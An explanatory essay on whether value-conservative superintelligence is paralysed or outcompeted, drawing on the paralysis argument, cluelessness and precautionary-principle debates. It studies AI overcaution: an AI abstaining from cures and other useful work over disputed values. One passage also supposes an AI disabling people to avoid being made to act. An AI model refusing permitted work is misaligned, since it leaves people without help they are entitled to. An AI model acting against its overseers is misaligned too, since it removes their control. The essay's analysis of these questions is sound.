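# Paralysis and competitiveness objections to value-conservative superintelligence

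## What is a value-conservative AI, and what are the two objections to it?

A value-conservative AI declines to act, or asks first, when an action depends on a question of value that people have not settled. The idea matters most for superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. Such a system could do enormous good, but it could also change parts of human life that nobody has ever needed an opinion about.

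Suppose a superintelligence finds a cure for dementia that also leaves people irreversibly calmer, more trusting and less ambitious than they were before they fell ill. Some families would accept it at once, while others would feel that the person who came home was not quite the person who fell ill. People don't agree on whether such a cure is acceptable, and a value-conservative AI would not impose an answer by going ahead with it.

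Critics have two objections to building a superintelligence this way. The first is that almost everything worth doing raises some question of this kind, so the AI could do almost nothing. The second is that less cautious systems would displace it.

### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

The word "conservative" here comes from a problem about learning from examples, not from politics. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the problem with a guessing game. (Arbital was a reference site where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.) One player has a category of numbers in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. The other player has to guess the category.

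A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that lets in as little as possible. "All odd numbers" fits every answer and is about as simple as a rule can be, but it also lets in −1 and 9<sup>999</sup>, which are not much like the numbers that got a yes. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits just as well and lets in only nine numbers. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and lets in seven. The bare list of four is the narrowest category, but a learner that used it could never accept a fifth number.

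A wrong guess about numbers is harmless, but a wrong rule is dangerous in a powerful AI that will manufacture whatever fits it. One very early alignment proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of the outcome it should bring about. Under the simplest rule, a molecule-sized smiley face may count as a smile, and an AI that maximizes smiles will make those because it can make more of them. A conservative rule might count only smiles on the faces of real people who feel pleasure. Even then, the AI in Arbital's example might produce those smiles by giving people heroin, an existing drug with a known effect. The Arbital entry recommends conservatism only as one safety measure among several.

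In Yudkowsky's other example, an AI is shown five burritos and five things that are not burritos, then asked for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the five negative examples contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule may well permit a burrito that does. Adding a burrito with botulinum to the negative examples teaches the AI about that toxin, but not about ricin or radioactive iodine. An AI with a conservative concept doesn't need a list of poisons, because it stays close to the five good burritos, which happen not to be poisonous. However, its concept must be based on the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

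Conservatism can apply to the AI's plan for reaching a goal as well as to its concept of what counts as reaching it. Buying ingredients at a shop and cooking them is a conservative way to make a burrito, while building nanomachines to assemble one is not. If the strange plan is better in other respects, the AI can show the user the strange step before taking it. Cohen and Hutter (2020) formalize a similar intuition in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, with an agent that plans for the worst case and can let a mentor choose for it.

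A treatment can satisfy one kind of conservatism without satisfying the other. If a dementia patient recovers with a new temperament, the result may fall outside a conservative concept of "cured", even if the AI used an ordinary-looking pill. An AI could also use a swarm of molecular machines to restore the patient exactly as before, which would fit the concept even though the plan is not conservative at all.

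### From burritos to values

Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher who argued with Yudkowsky about the burritos, separated two situations. In one, people simply hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" the way they meant it. In the other, people could run some process to find out whether a thing is a burrito, and the AI only has to avoid mistakes about the result. Questions of value don't fit the second situation well. A laboratory can test a burrito for ricin, but there is no comparable test for whether it is all right to give someone a cure that changes their temperament.

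Caution about values differs from caution about unfamiliar things. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with us. Almost everyone would say no. He then asks about brainwashing people into obedience, and supposes that an AI could do it through that same conversation. Outwardly, the plan would be very conventional. The opposite case, in which something unfamiliar raises no dispute about values, is at least as common. For example, a new enzyme that dissolved kidney stones might be as strange as any nanomachine, but nobody would object to it on grounds of value.

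An unsettled value question is one that informed people disagree about, or that current human values don't answer. Medicine already has examples of the first kind. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes alter the activity of part of the brain. They also use it experimentally for some psychiatric illnesses. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviews 77 texts on the ethics of this and related treatments. It describes a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who felt that the operation had given her a more "normal" self, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views.

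Part of that dispute is factual. Some ethicists think that other writers have misread a small number of studies, and that what looks like a changed personality is often difficulty readjusting to ordinary life. Better data could settle this, but not whose view of the real self should guide treatment when patient and family differ. The word "informed" in the definition is meant to pick out questions of the latter kind. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses an even harder case, a 62-year-old Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease whose stimulation caused a lasting manic state that medication could not control. While the device was on, he counted as mentally incompetent, so he could not give informed consent to his own treatment. One ethicist has treated the case as a problem of authenticity and another as a problem of autonomy, and Richter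 finds no way to dissolve it.

The second sort of unsettled question is one on which people don't really have a view yet. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example from a 1950 opinion survey. When Americans were asked first about "communist" journalists, 36% agreed that they should be allowed to report freely from the USA, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be allowed to report freely from the USSR. When the questions came in the opposite order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. According to the essay, it is a mistake to ask which answer was the true one for people whose answers depended on the order. They had some attachment to both press freedom and their country, but had not ranked the two.

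When an unsettled value question leaves it unclear whether an action is good, the AI abstains, which means it does not take the action and does something else instead, called the default. In the dementia case, the default might be to do nothing, prescribe the best existing drugs, or ask patients, families or some public body whether they accept the change.

Engineers use the word "abstention" differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses it for models declining to respond when their output may be unreliable or harmful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that choose between answering, asking and abstaining, and proposes that a system hand a case to a human expert when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. This rule makes sense where the expert is more likely to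 be right. On an unsettled value question there may be no such expert, and an AI that followed the rule strictly might often act without asking. The AI in the dementia case may know exactly what its cure will do, but it asks because the decision belongs to the people whom the cure would change, or because they may yet come to a view.

### Why anyone would want such an AI

A superintelligence would create options that human values never had to judge. Nobody can list options that humans could not have dreamed of, so Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants. The ants have clear preferences about anteaters, but a council of humans also has to work out whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, and Conitzer doubts that this question has a meaningful answer. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*,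 likewise expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them.

A wrong guess may also be permanent. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* responds to the suggestion that developers give an AI a definition of "liberal democratic values" by asking whether anyone would want to be stuck with an off-the-cuff definition a million years later. The same worry arises on a smaller scale in the history of psychiatry. Surgeons could not undo a lobotomy, whereas doctors generally regard deep brain stimulation as reversible, as Shaw and colleagues note. A dementia cure that permanently altered a hundred million people would be more like a lobotomy. The mistake might also be hard to recognize, since patients whom the cure had made more trusting would quite possibly say they were glad of it.

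Bentham's Bulldog (2026) draws a different conclusion in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The paper proposes that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such an AI would try to make up its own mind about the cure.

### The paralysis objection

The paralysis objection is the claim that strict value conservatism rules out almost every useful action. As an argument it runs:

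1. Almost every consequential action depends on at least one unsettled value question.
2. Whenever an action depends on an unsettled value question, a value-conservative AI abstains.
3. When the AI abstains, the work that the action would have done remains undone.
4. Therefore, a value-conservative AI leaves almost all consequential work undone.

This argument applies easily to the dementia cure because the cure changes personality so much, but critics can also point to much milder treatments. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* describes a randomized trial that compared psilocybin, the active compound in "magic" mushrooms, with escitalopram, a standard antidepressant. After six weeks, neuroticism, the tendency to worry and low mood, had fallen in both groups, by an estimated 0.63 under psilocybin and 0.38 under escitalopram. Some of the drop on the personality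 questionnaire may just reflect recovery from depression. Still, if any change of temperament counts as an unsettled question, an AI that abstains from the dementia cure would seemingly have to abstain from a common antidepressant too.

In another of Conitzer's scenes, a fungus is killing the ants. The humans have identified it and may steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal because it is too far beyond any action that ants could understand. Many colonies collapse. The story shows that an AI could obey its restrictions perfectly and still withhold the help that mattered most. Because the story is invented, it cannot show how often a real AI would be stuck this way. Its rule also forbids actions that the ants would not recognize, which is not quite the same as forbidding actions whose value is unsettled.

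Having the AI consult people instead of doing nothing may not solve the problem. In the comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on AI that carries out bounded tasks set by people, Christiano objected that a system which needs human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision will rapidly become impractical. To make those decisions well, people would have to consult other AI systems, which would need people to make further decisions, so the human effort could grow exponentially.

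Two groups reject premise 2, that the AI abstains every time. One supports graded caution, which rises with the stakes and irreversibility of an action. The other wants the AI to follow a decision rule for moral uncertainty, such as averaging an option's merits across several moral theories. People who would give the AI only narrow tasks reject premise 1, at least for those tasks. People who would leave only the open questions to humans reject premise 3, because the AI would carry on with everything else and humans would supply the missing decisions.

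### The competitiveness objection

The competitiveness objection is the claim that value-conservative systems lose users, money or power to less cautious ones:

1. Caution about unsettled value questions costs performance.
2. Users and developers can choose less cautious systems, and enough of them will.
3. The systems that they choose then shape the outcome.
4. Therefore, less cautious systems shape the outcome, even on the questions that value-conservative systems left open.

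The second half of premise 2, that people will leave a cautious system, is easy to overlook. The conclusion depends on it, because people who can leave may still choose to stay.

Suppose one company's AI abstains from the dementia cure and asks for a public decision, while a rival's AI simply offers it. Families watching a parent decline may not wait. The rival gains their trust and their money, which it can spend on a stronger system. Ten years later the cure has changed the temperament of much of the older population, though no public body ever decided that it should. The first AI had no part in the change, but abstaining did not achieve its purpose, which was to keep the question open.

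The competitiveness objection does not depend on the paralysis objection. An AI with no rivals could still be paralyzed, and an AI that abstained only occasionally could still lose to a competitor that never did, if those few cases were valuable enough. Christiano also made an early version of the competitiveness objection in the same exchange. He thought that requiring actual human instructions, when an AI could predict them, would leave a system "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage".

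All four replies to the paralysis objection are also relevant to premise 1 of the competitiveness objection, since each is meant to let the AI do more and so give up less performance. People who hope a value-conservative AI could help prevent unsafe AI reject premise 2, because the less cautious systems would no longer be available.

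## Does almost every consequential action touch unsettled values?

The paralysis objection assumes that almost every consequential action depends on at least one unsettled value question. The meaning of "depends on" affects how plausible this is, because people can object to an action's aim, its means, or its unintended side effects.

In the case of the enzyme that dissolves kidney stones, hardly anyone would object to the aim. The means might be fine too, although if the AI could develop the enzyme only by testing it on monkeys, many people would say it shouldn't. The side effects are a harder problem because they have no obvious end. A patient who leaves the hospital a day early joins the traffic and slightly delays other drivers, which over a few generations could be enough to change who exists. If an AI had to show that nobody could dispute the value of everything that follows from an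 action, it could never release the enzyme or do much else.

So the premise is hard to believe if only aims count, and hard to deny if every remote effect does.

### The paralysis argument

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) make a similar argument about human beings. They address it to non-consequentialists, who think the rightness of an act depends on more than how good its results are. Most non-consequentialists believe that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm, and they tend to believe that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. In one standard case, a driver on a narrow path can save five people from the tide only by running over a walker. Most people think the driver should stop, even though the five will then drown.

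MacAskill and Mogensen combine these beliefs with the fact that a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes an egg, and so which child is born. Someone who drives to the supermarket for milk slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, so each trip has a significant chance of changing who is born. The new person will in turn delay other people, have children and perhaps cause a fatal crash. Eventually the trip leads to a great many deaths that would not otherwise have happened and, as far as anyone can tell, prevents just as many.

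The paper compares this to shaking a box that contains a pair of enchanted dice. Whoever shakes it gains a dollar, but a low roll saves someone's life and a high roll kills someone. Non-consequentialists should presumably leave the box alone, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing someone. Driving to the supermarket to buy milk looks like the same gamble, with the milk in place of the dollar.

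Suppose, for illustration, that we expect unforeseeable events to kill 100 people and save 100 others whether the shopper drives or stays at home. Count each life saved as 1, each death the shopper merely allows as −1, and each death the shopper causes as −3. Driving scores 100 − 300 = −200, while staying at home scores 100 − 100 = 0. Staying at home scores higher whenever causing a death counts as worse than allowing one, and the gap grows with the number of people in the future. Getting the milk cannot make up the difference. According to MacAskill and Mogensen, even saving a child's life cannot, because the child's own life and descendants would have unforeseeable effects too. The shopper should therefore do as little as possible. Retreating to a bomb shelter in Utah wouldn't help, since the shopper would first have to travel there and stock it.

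MacAskill and Mogensen think that this conclusion is absurd and that non-consequentialists have to give something up. A value-conservative AI faces a similar problem whether or not it accepts non-consequentialist ethics, because it applies a test to its actions but not to its default. If unforeseeable effects can make an action fail the test, every action fails. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that an AI banned from any behavior with some chance of causing serious harm could not act at all, since virtually everything has such a chance.

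D'Alessandro also doubts that an AI with these principles would be harmless. If it expected people to make it do something forbidden later, it might disable them first. A value-conservative AI should not do this, because disabling people is about as contentious as an action can be. But this holds only if the AI applies its test to everything it does, including anything it does to avoid being made to act later.

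### Which effects can an AI ignore?

The obvious reply is that unforeseeable effects don't matter morally, which is roughly the philosopher James Lenman's view. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that "foreseeable" would have to mean something like "probable enough", and that no single cut-off works. Suppose that pressing a button brings a small benefit and a chance, just below the cut-off, of killing one person. Anyone who then learned that the button might kill a million people, with the same probability, ought to reconsider pressing it.

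An AI cannot ignore harms just because other people's choices come in between, either. An arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator is not innocent just because the dictator's soldiers do the shooting. Nor can an AI ignore harms just because the process that causes them is complex. In another of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases, a stage magician has a machine with millions of parts that nobody understands, but if a volunteer presses its button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. A volunteer who pressed it would obviously have killed that person.

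These answers are convincing, but the magician's machine differs from the trip for milk because the volunteer knows that pressing the button puts somebody in danger, while the shopper has no reason to think that anyone in particular is in more danger if she drives than if she stays at home. D'Alessandro endorses a reply by Unruh (2023) that relies on this difference. Unruh holds that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it if the action doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. In the example with 100 deaths, the weight of 3 then falls to 1, so driving and staying at home both score 0 and the shopper may drive.

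MacAskill and Mogensen reject a related idea, that an action is justifiable if nobody can expect to be worse off. They imagine a town that might buy an AI-equipped ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever doing so would save a greater number of patients. Everyone in the town might be safer overall, yet buying the ambulance still seems wrong. This is a good objection to the idea that a net gain in safety justifies any action. It seems less damaging to Unruh's reply, because the ambulance exposes each resident to a new and specific danger, even though it reduces other dangers.

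The Effective Altruism Forum post *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* offers another reply. A driver unknowingly cuts off a man on his way to rob a bank, which delays the robbery by a few minutes. The driver has changed which robbery took place but has not harmed the victims. Similarly, a shopper who delays a couple by a few seconds changes which child they have, but they would have had a child anyway. The analogy only partly works, because the same bank would have lost its money either way, while a pedestrian killed by the new child's driving years later might otherwise have lived to ninety.

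The forum post also suggests that ordinary actions may do much more good than harm, so even a strong bias against harm would permit them. This reply works if the shopper only has to show that driving does more good than harm, but it fails against MacAskill and Mogensen's full argument, which compares driving with staying at home. If unforeseeable events save 400 people instead of 100, driving scores 400 − 300 = 100, but staying at home scores 400 − 100 = 300.

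Another option is to count only aims and means. According to the doctrine of double effect, intending harm or using it as a means is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports David O'Brien's suggestion that this doctrine could protect ordinary life from the paralysis argument, since shoppers neither intend distant deaths nor use them as a means. But the doctrine alone would probably permit too much. The jeep driver doesn't intend to kill the walker or need the walker's death to reach the beach, and most non-consequentialists still want to forbid the drive. *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist* argues that non-consequentialists should accept both double effect and the distinction between doing and allowing, or some replacement for each.

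An AI that checked only its aims and means would miss side effects in the same way. Suppose it designs a cheap blood test that detects a serious illness early in pregnancy. The aim is good and taking a blood sample is harmless, but the test also reveals the sex of the fetus, and in some places parents will use it to avoid having daughters. A value-conservative AI should notice such side effects, and it needs a way to take them seriously without also worrying about everyone it might delay in traffic.

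### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road, which might lead to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. These possibilities cancel out when we compare the expected values of the two choices, so only the foreseeable effects should affect the decision.

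The actual effects don't cancel out. If each one adds or subtracts the same amount at random, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, it is about 80 times the size of a single effect. Greaves argues that nobody has any reason to expect the total to favor one choice over the other.

Lenman objects that ignorance doesn't entitle people to treat two possibilities as equally likely. Applied without restriction, a rule that lets them do so does lead to contradictions. If a book of unknown color is either red or not red, the chance of red seems to be one half, but if it could be any of ten colors, the chance seems to be one tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule fails, but she thinks some restricted version must be right, since the statistics behind medical trials rely on similar reasoning. The two stories about the old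 lady mirror each other so exactly that it is hard to see how one could believe anything except that they are equally likely.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

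Simple cluelessness does not create an unsettled value question. Everyone agrees that the dictator would be terrible, but there is no reason to connect him with the old lady. Complex cluelessness can create one, but it doesn't always. How saving children affects birth rates is a factual question, however hard to answer, but whether it is better for more people to exist, if their lives are good, is a value question, because people who agreed about every fact could still disagree about it. An AI could also face an unsettled value question without being clueless, as it might with the dementia cure.

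This helps with the paralysis argument only if the AI lets the mirror-image possibilities cancel. MacAskill and Mogensen's shopper also faces simple cluelessness, but the possibilities don't cancel for her because the harms she causes count for more than the benefits. A value-conservative AI would have the same problem if it treated every conceivable disputed effect as a reason to abstain. It should instead check whether a disputed effect is more likely if it acts than under the default.

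Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, distinguishes causal links by how sensitive they are to circumstances, which helps to identify the side effects that matter. Flipping a switch turns on a lamp in almost any weather and whoever is in the room, so the link is insensitive. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a particular child, but only if countless other things happen in just the right way, so the link is highly sensitive. Friederich argues that people can generally set aside effects of the sensitive kind. The blood test's effect on the number of daughters is insensitive, because it would happen wherever parents have the test and a strong preference for sons. Friederich admits that the distinction is a matter of degree, so an AI would still face borderline cases.

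Researchers can often investigate insensitive effects. Friederich reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether bednets might make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, disrupt local markets for nets, cause unequal treatment within communities, or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. Evidence like this removes some doubts that might otherwise seem like reasons for an AI to abstain.

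A superintelligence might find this harder than people do because it can foresee more of the effects of its actions. A health ministry that approves a new drug has no idea whether it will make the country more or less religious in sixty years. If an AI could predict that the drug would make the country less religious, the effect would no longer be a case of simple cluelessness, and the AI would face an unsettled value question. Chaotic effects, such as who meets whom in traffic, may remain unpredictable even for a superintelligence, but its foresight would still make the first premise truer for it than for us.

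MacAskill and Mogensen's way out of paralysis would not suit a value-conservative AI. They suggest that non-consequentialists could accept a very demanding morality in which everything they do serves the long-term future. The forum post objects that any action which makes a long human future more likely also makes a future full of suffering more likely, which a strong bias against harm would also forbid. Friederich thinks that long-term projects usually involve complex cluelessness. For instance, research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions, and using the technology would also change rainfall. An AI that gave up buying milk to manage the climate would be replacing an almost undisputed action with a deeply divisive one.

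### Long plans

Even if an AI ignores remote effects, a long plan has many chances to raise an unsettled value question. Suppose a plan to develop a drug has 200 steps, and each step has an independent 1% chance of raising one. The chance that the whole plan raises none is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. If the chance at each step is only 0.1%, that figure rises to about 82%. If remote effects counted, nearly every step would raise a question, and the AI would probably stop at the first step.

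The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that steps are independent is doubtful, because the same dispute tends to recur within a project. Twenty steps might all involve experiments on monkeys, and a single decision about those experiments would settle all twenty. Suppose the 200 steps fall into ten such groups, and each group has a 1% chance of raising one question that affects all its steps. Each step still has a 1% chance of being affected, but the plan now has about a 90% chance of finishing without raising a question.

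An AI can also change its plan. If it can replace nine out of ten disputed steps with undisputed ones, such as tests on human cells instead of monkeys, each step's risk of being disputed falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing the plan rises from 13% to 82%. The calculation is most worrying for projects with no alternative route, or for an AI that drops a whole project at the first disputed step.

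### How do people manage?

People act on disputed values all the time. Greaves points out that governments face complex cluelessness when deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes, and so do individuals when choosing a job or deciding whether to have children. Most people learn to live with some arbitrariness, and she regards constant paralysis over such decisions as closer to an illness than to good judgment. So disputed values need not stop an agent from acting, but people's ability to act on them doesn't explain what entitles anyone to do so.

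Doctors deal with unsettled values largely through consent. An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, even if her surgeon thinks this is a terrible mistake. The surgeon has to respect her refusal because the decision is hers, and nobody has to settle first whether her religion is true.

Courts often have no such person to defer to, and refusing to decide may amount to a decision. In 2000, English judges had to rule on whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins. The operation would kill the weaker twin, but without it both were likely to die within months. The parents refused on religious grounds, and the judges allowed the operation. Many thoughtful people believed the judges were wrong. The judges' authority came from the law, they had to publish their reasons, and a higher court could have overruled them. A government's authority is similar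 in some ways, since voters can remove the government and its successor can repeal most of what it did.

Some of this authority could extend to an AI. If a patient consents to an operation and a hospital takes responsibility for it, it isn't obvious why an AI surgeon should need more permission than a human one. Consent works less well when the effects reach people who never gave it. A hundred million patients might each agree to the dementia cure, but their neighbors and grandchildren would also have to live in a calmer, more trusting and less ambitious society. Voters can accept a government they disagree with partly because they can vote it out. They would have much less reason to accept the decisions of a superintelligence that nobody could overrule or switch off.

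Permission of this kind challenges the second premise, that the AI must abstain whenever a question is unsettled, because it gives the AI a reason to go ahead anyway. It doesn't refute the first premise, because people can still disagree about an action after somebody with authority has approved it. A parliament could approve the dementia cure, for example, without changing anyone's mind about it.

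## Does strict caution contradict itself?

A value-conservative AI tests what it might do but not what will happen if it abstains. This is hard to justify when both are contentious. Releasing the dementia cure would change the temperament of a hundred million people, but withholding it would leave them with a disease that also changes temperament, usually for the worse. If the AI applied its test to both options, it might have to reject both.

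Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem with the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it is real.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak form of the principle comes from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), accepts this form as a truism. People wear seat belts without proof that they will crash. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that governments have nevertheless often treated missing proof as a reason to wait.

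The strong form goes much further. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists issued the Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In the version that Sunstein criticizes, governments must regulate any possible threat to people or the environment that is even barely plausible scientifically, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation.

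A strict value-conservative AI is closer to the strong form, because a doubt is enough to stop it. Its doubts are harder to remove because they are about values instead of facts. Research can sometimes show that a chemical is safe, but it can't show that a change of temperament is acceptable.

### Every option carries a risk

Sunstein's argument against the strong principle has three steps:

1. The strong principle rules out every option that carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment.
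2. Every option carries such a risk, including leaving things as they are.
3. Therefore, the strong principle rules out every option, including leaving things as they are.

Sunstein supports the second step by pointing out that precautions have dangers of their own. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Even a rule with no such side effects costs money, which can harm health because poorer people tend to be less healthy.

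One example in Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration proposed lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which might have saved between 5 and 112 lives a year and would have cost over $200 million a year. Sunstein also cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs. At those rates, spending $200 million would cause between 4 and 29 deaths. On balance, the stricter limit might have saved as many as 108 lives a year or caused as many as 24 additional deaths.

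Lowering the arsenic limit could also lead people to stop using treated water. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers had to dig wells, in regions where natural arsenic could exceed 700 parts per billion. This is a risk-risk tradeoff, a choice in which reducing one risk creates or enlarges another. Keeping the old limit and lowering it might each kill people, so the strong principle forbids both.

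Sunstein doesn't vouch for these estimates, but his argument requires only that they might be right, since the strong principle applies to speculative risks too. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, objects that nobody could say how many households would switch to wells or how polluted the wells would be, and that opponents of regulation can use such possibilities to scare people. This is a fair criticism of how lobbyists argue, but it doesn't defend the strong principle, because that principle requires no more than speculation.

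According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers. This threshold removes many conflicts, but the principle still contradicts itself whenever the dangers of the precaution also pass the threshold. Steel makes the same argument about thresholds of evidence in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

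An AI that tested both releasing a treatment and withholding it would not always face a contradiction. It could release the enzyme that dissolves kidney stones, because nobody would object. But people disagree about releasing the dementia cure and would also disagree about keeping it from patients who want it, so an AI that had to avoid every disputed option could neither release it nor withhold it.

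A rule of avoiding disputed options can also lead to bad results without contradicting itself. Suppose an AI learns that someone will poison a city's water tonight, and it can identify the person only by reading everyone's private messages. People disagree about whether mass surveillance is ever justified, but they all agree that the poisoning would be terrible. An AI that simply avoided disputed options would reject the surveillance and let the attack happen.

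### Which risks would a cautious AI ignore?

Even if the strong principle rules out everything, many people believe they are following it. Sunstein thinks this is because they attend to some risks and overlook others. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In experiments, those who had just received a coffee mug valued it far more than those who hadn't. For the same reason, people notice the harm a new drug does much more than the good an unapproved drug would have done. People also tend to think that nature is benign. Most say that natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, though most toxicologists disagree. And people worry more about plane crashes than about heat waves, because plane crashes come to mind more easily.

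They may also think a policy is cautious only because they overlook its effects on people elsewhere. The European Union set strict limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen that mold produces on nuts and grain. Forecasters expected the limits to prevent about one death a year in a region where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the same limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64%, which would hurt the farmers who grow them.

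An AI wouldn't have to share these blind spots, and it could probably list the harms of abstaining more thoroughly than any government department. But its developers might train the blind spots into it by correcting it whenever somebody complains. If a cure changes a patient's temperament, she or her family can complain, but a patient who never heard of the cure can't complain that the AI withheld it. After years of such corrections, the AI might be very alert to the harm it causes but hardly notice the harm it fails to prevent.

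Value conservatism already leans this way, because only actions have to pass the test. In the dementia case, the AI would worry about the calmness the cure brings but take for granted the confusion and fear the disease brings. There is some reason for this, since families and doctors have long experience of dementia, but nobody has lived in a society where a drug has made a hundred million people more trusting. Sunstein agrees that caution about new risks makes sense when nobody knows their probabilities, but he thinks people's fear of new things goes well beyond this.

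### Can the principle be repaired?

Sachs defends the strong principle as a rule about who has to prove what. If a product poses a serious threat, the law restricts it until the company that wants to sell it shows the risk is acceptable. American states treat doctors this way by requiring a license to practice medicine. Licensing has dangers too, because it limits the number of doctors, and about 65 million Americans lived in areas with too few health professionals when Sachs wrote. Legislators in all fifty states still chose to require licenses. They can also make exceptions for dangers they foresee. For example, an international treaty bans the pesticide DDT but lets countries register to use it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

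Placing the burden of proof on the applicant removes the contradiction, because the regulator then doesn't have to meet the test. But it doesn't explain why the applicant should bear the burden. If licensing doctors is a good policy, it is because unqualified doctors would do more harm than a shortage of qualified ones, and nobody can know this without comparing the two risks. Sachs expects legislators to consider such tradeoffs when they write the law, so he and Sunstein may disagree less than they seem to.

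An AI could treat itself as the applicant. It would then have to justify the dementia cure, while nobody would have to justify withholding it. Since evidence can't settle whether the new temperament is acceptable, the AI would need permission instead of proof. A more serious difficulty is that some threats have no applicant. Sachs admits that his principle is a poor fit for natural disasters and contagious diseases, because no company is proposing them. Dementia and the man with the poison have no applicant either, so a burden of proof would restrict the AI's remedies but not the threats themselves.

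The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle to catastrophes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his proposal, which is based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is much too timid. If one option is worth either 7 or 6 and another is worth either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first just to rule out a 5. Gardiner therefore uses it only under four conditions:

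- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

Under these conditions the rule is clear, but it doesn't always favor abstaining. It gives an AI no reason to withhold the dementia cure, since withholding it guarantees patients nothing they would be content with. In the water case, the likely catastrophe comes from abstaining, so the rule favors acting unless reading the messages could lead to something equally bad. Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make decisions so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. That is a weakness in a general theory of precaution but might be an advantage for an AI, whose designers could start with the cases on which most rules agree.

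Steel prefers to rely on proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it, and efficient if it has the smallest drawbacks of the consistent precautions. Suppose an AI follows the rule "avoid anything that will permanently change people's temperament." This rule recommends withholding the dementia cure, but it also recommends against doing so, because untreated dementia permanently changes people's temperament. Withholding the cure is therefore not a consistent precaution.

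A better rule would be to ask the patient or the family before giving any treatment that permanently changes temperament. Asking doesn't change anyone's temperament, unless the delay lets the disease get worse. It also does far less harm than suspending the cure worldwide for ten years, although it doesn't help neighbors who would rather not live in a more trusting society. In the water case, the AI could warn the police and have the pumps shut off overnight without invading anyone's privacy.

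Proportionality requires a range of possible precautions. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* notes that the charge of paralysis applies especially where officials use the principle for yes-or-no decisions. An AI that could only go ahead or stop would often have no proportionate response available. Even with more options, several rules might pass the consistency test but lead to different actions, and somebody would still have to choose among the rules.

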